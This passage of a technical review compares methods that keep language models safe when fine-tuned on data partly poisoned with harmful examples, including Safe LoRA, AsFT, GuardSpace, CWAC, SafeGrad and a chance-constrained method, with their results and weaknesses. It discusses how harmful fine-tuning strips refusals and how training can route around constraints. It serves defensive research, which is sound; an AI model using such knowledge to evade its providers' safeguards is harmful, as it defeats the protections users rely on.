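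A more informative test used 1,000 dialogue summaries and the same 100 harmful examples. Plain LoRA ended with an attack success rate of 45.5% and a summary score of 50.7%. Safe LoRA edited about 11% of the layers and ended with an attack success rate of 8.8% and a summary score of 49.8%, so it kept most of the useful learning. Mixing in safety examples did about as well, at 10.3% and 50.2%. On Llama-3-8B, Safe LoRA had to edit about 35% of the layers, and the safety examples protected slightly better.

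On the harmless Alpaca data, Safe LoRA looks much stronger than the baseline of mixing safety examples into the training data. The attack success rate was 6.7% with Safe LoRA and 80% with mixing. But the baseline apparently had only ten safety examples among about 50,000 instructions, while Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples for 20,000 instructions.

### AsFT: penalize the sideways part during training

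Safe LoRA edits the update only after training has finished, when the model can no longer adapt to the loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference $V$ during training instead:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - \hat C)\,\Delta W\rVert_2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so $(I - \hat C)\,\Delta W$ is what remains of the update after removing the part along $V$. In the two-weight example, the update (1, 4) has a remainder of (0, 4), with length 4. Suppose the task loss is half the squared distance from (1, 4). With $\lambda = 4$, training stops at (1, 0), where Safe LoRA ended. With $\lambda = 1$, it stops at (1, 3), a compromise between (1, 0) and (1, 4).

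Two measurements support penalizing the remainder. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and found that the updates were almost exactly at right angles to $V$, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0006. They also moved the weights in a straight line and measured how far the weights could shift before the model's safety failed. On their relative scale, Llama-2 stayed safe up to a shift of 0.129 along $V$ but only 0.010 along the harmful direction. The gap was wider for Qwen-2 and Gemma-2. The researchers call this shape a "narrow safety basin".

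They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks with a poison ratio of 10%. In AG News, the model identifies the topic of a news item. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general instructions with another model's.

| Method | Harmful score, SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Mean task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.0 | 17.6 | 56.0 | 20.4 | 63.1 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 9.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 59.9 |
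| Safe LoRA | 11.2 | 5.6 | 36.0 | 5.2 | 62.2 |
| AsFT | 6.0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 65.6 |

AsFT was the safest of these four methods on every task, although a version of Lisa in the same comparison scored slightly lower on SST-2, at 5.6. AsFT also doesn't seem very sensitive to $\lambda$, since any value between 0.1 and 10 worked reasonably well.

It's less clear that the safety gain comes from $V$. Random directions are also nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.0085. If $V$ is one long vector, as in these measurements, over 99.99% of a random update's squared length is perpendicular to $V$. AsFT would then penalize nearly the whole update, much as Lisa's proximal term does. In an ablation, penalizing only the part along $V$ didn't improve safety, but that part is so small that the result would be the same even if $V$ had nothing to do with safety. Swapping $V$ for a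 random direction would be a better test.

### When the developer releases only the aligned model

Both methods need the unaligned checkpoint. A provider that trained the model has it, and the Llama and Qwen families include one. But if a developer releases only the aligned model, people who download it can't use either method because they have no unaligned weights to subtract.

As a substitute, both papers suggest fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. This requires harmful requests paired with harmful answers, so the methods then need safety data.

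The two groups use the substitute in opposite ways. Hsu and colleagues subtract its weights from the aligned model's weights and project the update onto the difference, as before. Suppose harmful training moves the aligned model's weights from (3, 1) to (3, 5). The difference is then (0, −4), and projecting an update of (1, 4) onto it gives (0, 4), which keeps only the part that resembles harmful training. Yang and colleagues instead penalize movement along the harmful direction, which pushes the same update towards (1, 0).

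Both groups report better safety. On purely harmful data, Safe LoRA did about as well with the substitute as with the real base model. Shrinkage of the whole update can explain this result, which is hard to explain by the direction of $V$. On AG News, AsFT lost about half of its protection with the substitute. Its average harmful score was 9.0, compared with 3.2 with both checkpoints and 14.8 for plain fine-tuning. This is probably because a penalty on known harmful directions doesn't restrict other harmful ones.

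### Harmful prompts in place of a second model

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, do without the second checkpoint. Their method, GuardSpace, needs the aligned model and a set of harmful prompts, without answers. It runs the prompts through the model and records the inputs $X$ that reach each layer. From the matrix $XX^\top$ it finds the input directions that these prompts don't use, and builds a projector $P$ onto them. Training can change the layer only through $P$:

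$$(W' + BAP)\,X = W'X$$

$W'$ is the frozen part of the layer, and $A$ and $B$ are the trained LoRA matrices. Because $PX$ is zero, the layer's output on the calibration prompts stays the same however training changes $A$ and $B$. For example, if harmful prompts produce inputs only along (1, 0), training can change only how the layer responds to the second coordinate. A harmless input of (0, 1) gets the full effect of training. A new harmful prompt that produces (1, 0.5) is only partly protected, so the calibration prompts have to cover the kinds of harm that matter.

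GuardSpace also initializes $A$ and $B$ from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but the projector contributes much more to safety. On GSM8K with a poison ratio of 10%, the harmful score was 3.6 with the full method, 5.2 without this initialization, and 52.0 without the projector. A few hundred prompts were enough to build the projector. The harmful score was 24.8 with 120 prompts and levelled off at 4 to 6 with more than about 220.

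The comparison with AsFT, which scored 14.4 on the same task, is weaker than it looks. The figures for AsFT and the other baselines exactly match those in AsFT's paper, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. GuardSpace also trained rank-128 matrices, while AsFT used rank 8.

An earlier method, SaLoRA, takes a similar approach. Zhang and colleagues describe it as projecting the features that LoRA adds into a subspace orthogonal to the model's original safety features.

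ProCon constrains activations rather than weights. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, average a model's activations over malicious prompts, subtract the average over harmless prompts, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the refusal direction $r$. Earlier research had found that strengthening activations along $r$ makes a model refuse and that removing them makes it comply. ProCon records how far each token of the customer's training answers lies along $r$ before training, and penalizes any change:

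$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} \left| r^\top x_t - r^\top x_0 \right|$$

Here $x_0$ is the initial activation and $x_t$ is the current one. Values of $\alpha$ around 0.1 or 0.2 improved safety without hurting task performance, but values of 1 or 2 hindered learning. The refusal direction drifted fastest during the first pass through the data, so the final version applies a strong constraint early and then relaxes it. It also adds 1,000 safety examples. With these examples, ProCon needs more supervision than a basic version of Safe Instruct.

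Du and colleagues also criticize the usual tests. SST-2 and AG News require only a one-word label, while most customers train for very different tasks. In their experiments on logic and maths problems mixed with general conversation, most of the methods that do well on labelling tasks failed. The criticism applies to AsFT, since most of its published tests use AG News. Of the four tasks in the table above, its harmful score was highest on GSM8K, where the model has to work through a problem.

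### CWAC: constraining both at once

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a limit on weights alone or activations alone is insufficient. Consider a layer with weights $W$, inputs $h$ and output $y = f(Wh)$. For small changes from the aligned values $W_0$ and $h_0$,

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

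where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term in the brackets is the effect of new inputs on the old weights, and the second is the effect of new weights on the old inputs. A weight constraint limits only the second term. An activation constraint limits only the first, and only on the prompts used to compute it, so the model may still respond differently to other harmful prompts.

The argument is correct for a single layer, but its conclusion is too strong for a whole model. For a fixed prompt, a layer's inputs can't change unless the weights of some earlier layer have changed, so a tight enough limit on all the weights would also limit how far the activations can move. The argument still applies to a limit that covers only some layers or some directions. Even then, the derivation gives only an upper bound on the drift, and a large upper bound doesn't prove that safety fails.

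Their method, CWAC (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints), combines two parts. The weight part is a projector much like GuardSpace's, applied to one matrix per layer in the middle of the network. The activation part uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a dense activation vector $r$ as a much longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r - b)\big), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

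TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder learns to make the reconstruction $\hat r$ match $r$ as closely as possible, so a few active features have to carry most of the information. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something recognizable, such as refusal. Peng and colleagues select the 100 features most critical to safety. During fine-tuning, they penalize any change in these features on harmful prompts and let the other features change freely.

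CWAC was tested on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with all weights fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples per task for three passes. Averaged over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, it lowered the harmful score from 52.5 to 10.8 for Llama-2-7B, from 66.0 to 9.8 for Llama-3-8B, from 42.2 to 10.1 for Gemma-2-9B and from 64.5 to 24.2 for Mistral-7B. Task accuracy was about the same as with plain fine-tuning, whereas AsFT lowered it on all four models.

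The ablation tests the main claim more directly. The table shows mean harmful scores over the same three tasks.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

(These means come from the individual task scores. The published average for weights only on Llama-2 is 17.8, which doesn't match them.)

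Combining the constraints clearly helped Llama-3 and Gemma-2, but the gain on Llama-2 was under two points. On Mistral, the weight constraint alone was safer than the combination on all three tasks, although the combination had better task accuracy. The weight constraint alone removed about two thirds or more of the harm on every model, so "insufficient" overstates the result. It would be fairer to say that adding the second constraint usually helps.

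CWAC also became less effective as the share of harmful data grew. On SST-2 with Llama-2-7B, its harmful score rose from 10.5 at a poison ratio of 5% to 30.8 at 50%. In the same experiments, AsFT scored 39.9 at 10%, but its own paper reports 6.0 for the same model, task and ratio. One group trained all the weights, while the other used LoRA. Their results also differ for plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, where Llama-2-7B reached 70.8% accuracy in one paper and 23.8% in the other. Harmful scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking these methods.

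The method needs little computation. Training the autoencoder took about 6.5 hours on one GPU, building the projector took 18 minutes, and each fine-tuning run took less than 10% longer. A provider can reuse the autoencoder and projector for every customer of the same model. But the method needs more supervision data than GuardSpace, which built its projector from a few hundred prompts. The autoencoder was trained on about 100 million tokens of text, 70% of it from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses.

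### The objection from redundant parameters

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole approach, because a model has billions of parameters and a constraint restricts only some of the ways they can change. If the constraint blocks one way of lowering the loss on harmful data, training can find another that satisfies it. The model then stops refusing harmful requests, even though the values the provider monitors stay within their limits.

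To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. Harmless training without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2. With a penalty on changes in the activations instead, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 with almost no further drift. They also found that harmful behaviour could return along many unrelated directions in the weights, so blocking a few wouldn't be enough.

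Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, constrains the last hidden state, the vector $h$ that the final layer produces at the end of the prompt. The model scores each possible next token $t$ by $h^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. However the earlier layers change, "Sure" can beat the first word of a refusal only if $h$ moves. The method stores $h_{\text{ref}}$, the aligned model's final state, for a set $S$ of harmful prompts called anchors, and penalizes movement away from it:

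$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

On SST-2 with 10% poisoned data, a single anchor lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Anchors could be chosen at random from a pool of harmful questions. With eight anchors, the average harmful score over four tasks was 5.7, compared with 70.7 for plain fine-tuning and 52.5 for Lisa. Task accuracy matched plain fine-tuning, and training took about 7% longer.

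To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured how far other prompts lay from the anchor in the final layer. The average distance was 2.5 for harmful prompts and 6.8 for harmless ones. Holding the anchor in place therefore seems to hold nearby prompts in place too.

### How far the objection reaches

The distance experiment shows that staying close to the aligned weights doesn't guarantee safety, but not that every distance limit fails. The constraints were penalties, which training can override if the gain on the fine-tuning task is large enough, and a tighter limit might have worked. The bound that Chen and colleagues proved still applies if the permitted radius is small enough, though the model may then learn very little.

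The evidence also doesn't cover most of the methods above, since the comparison includes Lisa and three other defences but not Safe LoRA, AsFT, GuardSpace or CWAC. The objection is strongest against a method that forbids a few known directions, such as AsFT with a substitute for the base model. GuardSpace instead allows only changes that have no effect on its calibration prompts. Its harmful score stayed between 1.2 and 3.6 at poison ratios up to 20%. But its published curve over time covers only eight passes through the data, whereas Lu and colleagues ran their longest test for fifty.

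Their own result is the best evidence against a strong version of the objection, that training will always get around a constraint if it can. Fixing the final state of one prompt leaves almost every parameter free to change. Training could have gotten around this constraint, for instance by making the model refuse the anchor and comply with everything else, but it didn't. Whether a constraint works seems to depend on whether it affects something that harmful prompts share. In an ablation that supports this, the same penalty on an intermediate layer left the harmful score above 50, probably because later layers could undo its effect, and only penalizing the final layer brought it down to 5.8.

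The single anchor fixes the state that produces the first token of an answer, but nothing directly constrains the tokens after that. Lu and colleagues say that it doesn't stop jailbreaks at the time of use. It also doesn't teach safety, because it preserves whatever the aligned model already does with that prompt. The harmless prompts in their distance measurement were film reviews, which are very different from requests for dangerous help. A question about how to kill weeds may lie much closer to the anchor, and the experiments didn't test whether the model would still answer it.

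## Correcting each training step against a safety dataset

Projectors and anchors are restrictions on how a model may change, set before training begins. A provider can instead check each update during training. It keeps a set of safety examples, uses a few of them to estimate how the next step would affect safety, and corrects the step if it would make the model less safe. SafeGrad, from 2025, makes this correction with a projection. A method published in September 2026 adds an explicit limit on how much performance on the safety examples may decline.

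### SafeGrad: remove the part that conflicts

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compared the gradient of the customer's task with the gradient of a safety loss as they raised the share of harmful examples in the training data. The two gradients conflicted more as that share rose, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.02 on clean data to −0.05 with 25% harmful examples and −0.16 when every example was harmful.

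When the two conflict, SafeGrad replaces the task gradient $g$ with the projected gradient $g'$ described earlier. It then adds the safety gradient $s$ itself, with weight $\rho$:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g' + \rho\, s$$

In the earlier example, with $s = (1, 0)$ and $g = (-3, 4)$, the projected gradient was $(0, 4)$, so with $\rho = 1$ the final gradient is $(1, 4)$. A step against it lowers the safety loss and still moves the second weight as far as a step against $g$ would. Mixing the two losses without the projection would give $(-2, 4)$, and a step against that gradient would raise the safety loss.

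The projection removes very little from any one step. At a cosine of −0.16, it removes only about 2.6% of the task gradient's squared length, so the model should still learn the customer's task nearly as well. The damage that SafeGrad prevents probably comes from small pushes in the same direction that add up over hundreds of steps.

For the safety loss, Yi and colleagues use the KL divergence from the aligned reference model, computed on harmful prompts:

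$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \parallel P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The reference model supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each safety example carries much more information than a written refusal, which specifies only the token that should come next. Far fewer examples are therefore needed. With ten safety examples, the KL version ended with a harmful score of 4.6, while a version trained on the refusals ended at 31.5. With 20 examples, the KL version reached 3.5, and using up to 200 didn't lower it further.

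At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. This loss therefore provides no gradient to project against until the model has drifted a little. It also can't make a model safer than its reference, except by accident.

The main test used Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with 1,000 examples based on SST-2 and 100 safety examples. The table gives harmful scores at different poison ratios.

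| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7% |

At 5%, mixing in the safety examples works just as well. SafeGrad's advantage is that its score hardly changes as the data get worse. The score also stayed low on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 2.9 and 5.8. On the GSM8K maths benchmark, the model trained with SafeGrad scored 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for the one trained without a defence.

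SafeGrad still requires choosing a weight, $\rho$, but the choice matters less than it does for a plain penalty. When Yi and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, the harmful score fell only from 4.4 to about 3.4, and accuracy fell by roughly one point. They did not test datasets with more than 25% harmful data.

### Other ways to resolve the conflict

Zhang and colleagues, who criticised fixed weights between safety and task, built a stricter projection called SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning). It computes the safety gradient from a single example, a question about how to get around safety checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. SPF arranges this gradient as one matrix per block of weights and finds the strongest directions in each. Zhang and colleagues say about ten are enough. When the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SPF removes the part of the task gradient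 that lies along those directions, whereas SafeGrad removes only one direction in the whole space of weights.

Five passes over 100 harmful examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5% without SPF, but only to 1.9% with it. Mistral-7B's rate went from 23.6% to 24.0% with SPF, so SPF kept both models close to their starting rates, whether those were low or high. When fine-tuned on maths, Llama reached 84.7% accuracy with SPF and 84.9% without it.

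Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety a projected step can cost:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{t+1}) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_t) \le \frac{L_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g'_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_s$ bounds how sharply the safety loss can curve. A step at right angles to the safety gradient has no first-order effect on the safety loss, but it can still change the loss slightly because of this curvature. Halving the learning rate cuts the bound for each step to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total bound falls by roughly half.

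The proof assumes the step is exactly at right angles to the safety gradient. In practice, the ten strongest directions capture about 85% of the squared size of Llama's safety gradient, and the rest goes unprotected. That gradient is also computed from one example, so it only approximates the gradient of a full safety set. The bound explains why a small learning rate helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model is safe.

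With harmless data, Yi and colleagues found no conflict with safety, while Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients for maths and code mostly pointed against it. The task probably explains the difference, since Yi and colleagues worked by default with one-word labels for film reviews. If so, correcting every step is useful for ordinary customers as well as against attackers.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports conflicts in a large fraction of training steps, but at each conflict its method picks at random which of the two gradients to correct, so that it doesn't always favor the same goal. In the example above, correcting the safety gradient turns (1, 0) into (0.64, 0.48). Adding the uncorrected task gradient gives (−2.36, 4.48), which raises the safety loss faster than plain mixing would. On some steps, the method therefore protects the customer's task at the expense of safety, which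 makes it closer to a balance between two goals than to a constraint.

### How an average hides severe failures

SafeGrad computes its safety gradient from the average loss over a batch of safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, object to controlling an average because it can be good even when the results on a few prompts are terrible.

They measure damage separately for each safety example, which consists of a prompt $x_i$ and a safe answer $y_i$:

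$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the safe answer under the reference model, and the second is its log-probability under the model being fine-tuned. If the reference model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.8 and the model being fine-tuned gives it 0.4, the degradation is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A negative value means the safe answer has become more likely.

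Suppose that after fine-tuning, the loss on 90 out of 100 safety examples has fallen by 0.3 and the loss on the other ten has risen by 2. Average loss has fallen by 0.07, so the model satisfies a limit on average degradation and appears safer by that measure, even though the safe answer is now only about a seventh as likely on ten of the prompts.

This offsetting also happens in practice. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started with a model whose average harm score was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training against the average brought no improvement because the constraint was already satisfied. When they penalized only the unsafe responses, so that very safe ones could no longer offset them, the number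 of unsafe responses fell.

An average can mislead even when no example improves, because many unchanged examples dilute a few bad ones. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that if mean degradation is limited to $\mu$, the share of examples that degrade by more than a threshold $\tau$ can still be anything below $\mu/\tau$. With a mean limit of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, nearly a fifth of the examples could fail. But if improvements count as zero instead of offsetting degradation, then by Markov's inequality this share is at most $\mu/\tau$, so a strict enough limit on the mean does control how many examples fail.

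### A limit on the share of damaged examples

Entesari and Fazlyab limit that share directly. Their chance constraint says that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ safety examples may degrade by more than $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Gradient descent therefore can't use the count to determine which way to move the weights.

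They therefore replace the indicator with a ramp that is never below it:

$$c(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ 1 + \beta(\Delta_i(\theta) - \tau)\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

An example exactly at the threshold counts as 1, and one beyond it counts as more than 1. Below the threshold, the contribution falls to zero over a distance of $1/\beta$. Since the ramp always overestimates the number of failures, any model that satisfies $c(\theta) \le 0$ also satisfies the original constraint. The ramp also rules out some models that the original constraint would accept.

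The value of $c$ is the state of the provider's safety budget. If it is negative, some of the budget is unspent, and if it is positive, the model has overspent. The method allows a training step to use up the budget only at a limited rate. Let $d_0$ be the direction that ordinary fine-tuning would take. The method finds the direction $d$ closest to $d_0$ that satisfies

$$\nabla c \cdot d \le -\kappa\, c$$

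The left side is the rate at which $c$ would rise along $d$, and the gain $\kappa$ determines how quickly training may spend what remains. The solution has a closed form:

$$d = d_0 - \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\nabla c \cdot d_0 + \kappa\, c}{\lVert \nabla c \rVert^2}\right)$$

In a simple example, the desired direction is (2, −1), the constraint gradient is (1, 0), the constraint value is −0.5 and the gain is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise $c$ at a rate of 2, but the remaining budget permits a rate of only 0.5. The correction is therefore $\lambda = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and the new direction is (0.5, −1). The model still moves towards higher $c$, but more slowly, and its movement in the harmless second direction is unchanged.

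With a constraint value of −3, the budget would be large enough that the step would need no correction. With a value of +0.5, the correction would be 2.5 and the direction would be (−0.5, −1), which moves the model back towards safety. SafeGrad's projection would give (0, −1) in all three cases, before it adds its safety gradient. SafeGrad has no budget, so it blocks a small conflict at the start of training as completely as one that comes after heavy damage.

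In the experiments, $\kappa$ is the inverse of the learning rate $\eta$, so each step changes $c$ by at most about $-\eta\kappa c = -c$. To the extent that this linear approximation is accurate, a single step may use up the whole remaining budget, and a single step after a violation should fully repair it.

### What the published settings enforce

The main experiments use a threshold of 0.1, a slope of 10 and a tolerance of 0.05. With these numbers the ramp simplifies:

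$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1)\big) = \max(0,\ 10\,\Delta_i)$$

The constraint then limits the mean of $10\max(0, \Delta_i)$ to 0.05, so mean positive degradation can't exceed 0.005. By Markov's inequality, this limits the share of failures, since at most 0.005/0.1, or 5%, of the examples can degrade by 0.1 or more. The experiments thus still enforce an average, though a strict one in which improvement on some examples can't offset degradation on others. Peng and colleagues had already used the positive part of a harm score in the same way in 2024.

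The table shows how different limits would judge three imaginary models, each with 100 safety examples.

| Degradation | Mean | Share above 0.1 | Mean positive degradation | Mean of the worst five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 0.004 | 0.004 | 0% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 90 at −0.3, ten at 2 | −0.07 | 10% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 96 at 0, four at 5 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.2 | 4 |

A limit of 0.005 on the ordinary mean would accept the second model. The chance constraint rejects the second model but accepts the third, because it counts only how many failures there are, not how severe they are. The surrogate with the published settings accepts only the first model, but it would still allow one example in a thousand to degrade by 5, which cuts the probability of the safe answer to less than 1% of what it was.

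*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to averages and describes another remedy, conditional value-at-risk. This is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, as in the last column of the table. It reflects both the number and the severity of the worst cases, so it suits uses such as medical advice, where a single severe failure may be unacceptable.

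Because of the simplification, the correction with the published settings gives the same weight to every example that has degraded at all, whether by 0.001 or by 5. Entesari and Fazlyab, however, describe it as emphasizing examples near or above the threshold. Replacing the ramp with an exponential curve would give more weight to examples that have degraded more. With the same slope, an example that has degraded by 0.5 would count about 55 times as much as one that has degraded by 0.1. They discuss this version but use the ramp in their experiments.

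Their own test of the settings suggests that controlling the worst cases isn't the main reason the method works. On SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-4B, they varied the tolerated share from 1% to 20%, and the harmful score stayed between 0.300 and 0.320 with no trend. They also tried a slope of 1, which makes the ramp equal $0.9 + \Delta_i$ for any example that hasn't improved by more than 0.9. The constraint is then nearly an ordinary average with a strict target, a mean improvement of about 0.85. This version scored 0.303, compared with 0.320 for the published slope, and its worst 1% of responses looked slightly less harmful too. Differences this small may be noise, but they give no sign that an average with a strict enough target protects less.

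### Half the data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab ran plain fine-tuning, seven published defences and their own method under the same conditions, which avoids the problem of comparing scores from different papers. Theirs is one of the more useful comparisons, even though they had a stake in the result.

The experiments used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was trained first on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labelled as safe, then for 20 passes on 1,000 task examples, half of them harmful. A classifier judged the answers to 700 other harmful prompts, and accuracy was measured on 200 test questions. The table shows the GSM8K results for Qwen-3.5-4B. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned models' scores are averages over three runs.

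| Model or method | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.280 |
| After safety training (the reference) | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| Lisa | 0.532 | 0.290 |
| SafeGrad | 0.495 | 0.542 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.358 | 0.135 |
| AsFT | 0.348 | 0.138 |
| Chance-constrained method | 0.360 | 0.267 |

Three methods kept harm close to the reference level. Safe LoRA and AsFT did so by learning nothing, since their accuracy ended below the reference's 0.170. The chance-constrained method did learn something. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be judged by how much they learn while keeping harm within the permitted level, because the aim is to get the most accuracy within that limit.

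By that test their method does best, but not by much. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.110 across the three runs, and its mean accuracy of 0.267 is slightly below the original model's before any training. AsFT and Safe LoRA did better on the worst prompts. At the 90th percentile, the classifier's estimated probability of harm was 0.780 for the new method, 0.737 for AsFT and 0.720 for Safe LoRA.

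A customer who wants a maths tutor might well prefer SafeGrad, which kept most of the accuracy and prevented about half of the added harm. The case for SafeGrad is stronger when less of the training data is harmful. With 5% harmful data, the chance-constrained method's harmful score was only 0.029 lower than SafeGrad's (0.386 versus 0.415), but its accuracy was about 23 percentage points lower (0.395 versus 0.623).

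The new method's advantage is clearer on the labelling tasks. On SST-2 with half the data harmful, it had a harmful score of 0.340 and an accuracy of 0.957, compared with 0.445 and 0.967 for SafeGrad. Its harmful score rose only from 0.311 to 0.340 as the poison ratio went from 5% to 50%, while that of plain fine-tuning rose from 0.425 to 0.546. On AG News, the new method beat SafeGrad on both measures. A model needs to change little to learn labels, so a tight safety budget reduces its accuracy only slightly.

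The maths figures need some caution. In this study, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 18.5% of the GSM8K problems before any training, compared with 76.7% in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Entesari and Fazlyab cut off answers after 256 tokens and required an exact match on the extracted result, which may account for much of the gap. If so, plain fine-tuning may have partly taught the model to answer briefly in the expected form.

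### When the reference is already worse

Safety training made Qwen-3.5-4B safer but the other two models less safe. Before any fine-tuning on harmful data, training on the 5,000 supplied pairs raised the harmful score from 0.434 to 0.546 for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 0.553 to 0.786 for Llama-3.1-8B. The chance constraint measures degradation relative to the model after this step, so it did not reverse the increase. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the constrained models scored 0.548 and 0.794, still well above their scores before safety training.

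The cause isn't clear. This dataset labels a response "safe" if it is harmless, even if it isn't a refusal, and a model that learns to answer harmful questions politely may fail on harder ones. The safety stage also used a learning rate fifty times as high as the later fine-tuning, and it reduced accuracy on several tasks. A provider should check that its safety data improve the model before using them as the standard for later training.

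The judge may overstate the absolute level of harm. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.5% for the same original Llama model, though they used different prompts and a different classifier. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark or judge can change whether fine-tuning appears to have done harm. The increase from 0.553 to 0.786 is harder to dismiss because both figures come from the same judge and prompts.

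The constraint can also use a safer reference model. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that acts both before and during fine-tuning, and its first stage gave Qwen-3.5-4B a harmful score of 0.204. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to this safer model and fine-tuned it on the poisoned maths data. The harmful score rose to 0.347, and accuracy was 0.198. With Antibody's own second stage instead of the constraint, the harmful score was higher, at 0.519, but the model learned the maths task better. On SST-2 and AG News, using both Antibody stages was safer than combining the first stage with the constraint.

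The constraint therefore preserved a good reference much less well than a mediocre one. Entesari and Fazlyab offer two explanations. The first is that they had tuned the threshold for the ordinary reference and didn't adjust it. The second, more fundamental one is that the constraint only monitors the probability of fixed safe answers, which apparently doesn't fully capture the extra safety that Antibody provides.

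The paper lists this reliance on a fixed safety dataset among the method's limits. A model can keep assigning a high probability to the stored answer and still respond badly to prompts the dataset doesn't cover. The paper suggests scoring the model's own responses with a reward model instead. This would track changes in the model's behaviour, but it would require another source of judgment about what is safe.

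### A guarantee that needs exact gradients

In theory, a model that starts within its safety budget never leaves it. The proof assumes that training is a continuous movement and that it uses the exact value and gradient of $c$ over the whole safety set. Real training estimates the value and gradient from ten safety examples at a time.

A batch of ten examples is too small to show reliably whether the whole safety set is over a 5% limit. With the published settings, one example that has degraded by 0.06 puts its batch over the limit, even if the 4,990 examples outside the batch are unharmed. A batch can also contain no damaged examples when the whole set is over the limit. Over 2,000 training steps, each safety example comes up only about four times. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to $c$ to offset some of this error, which reduces violations but doesn't restore the guarantee.

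The derivation assumes a plain step along the corrected direction, but the listed training settings use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update and mixes in earlier gradients. The resulting update may violate the constraint even if the corrected direction satisfies it.

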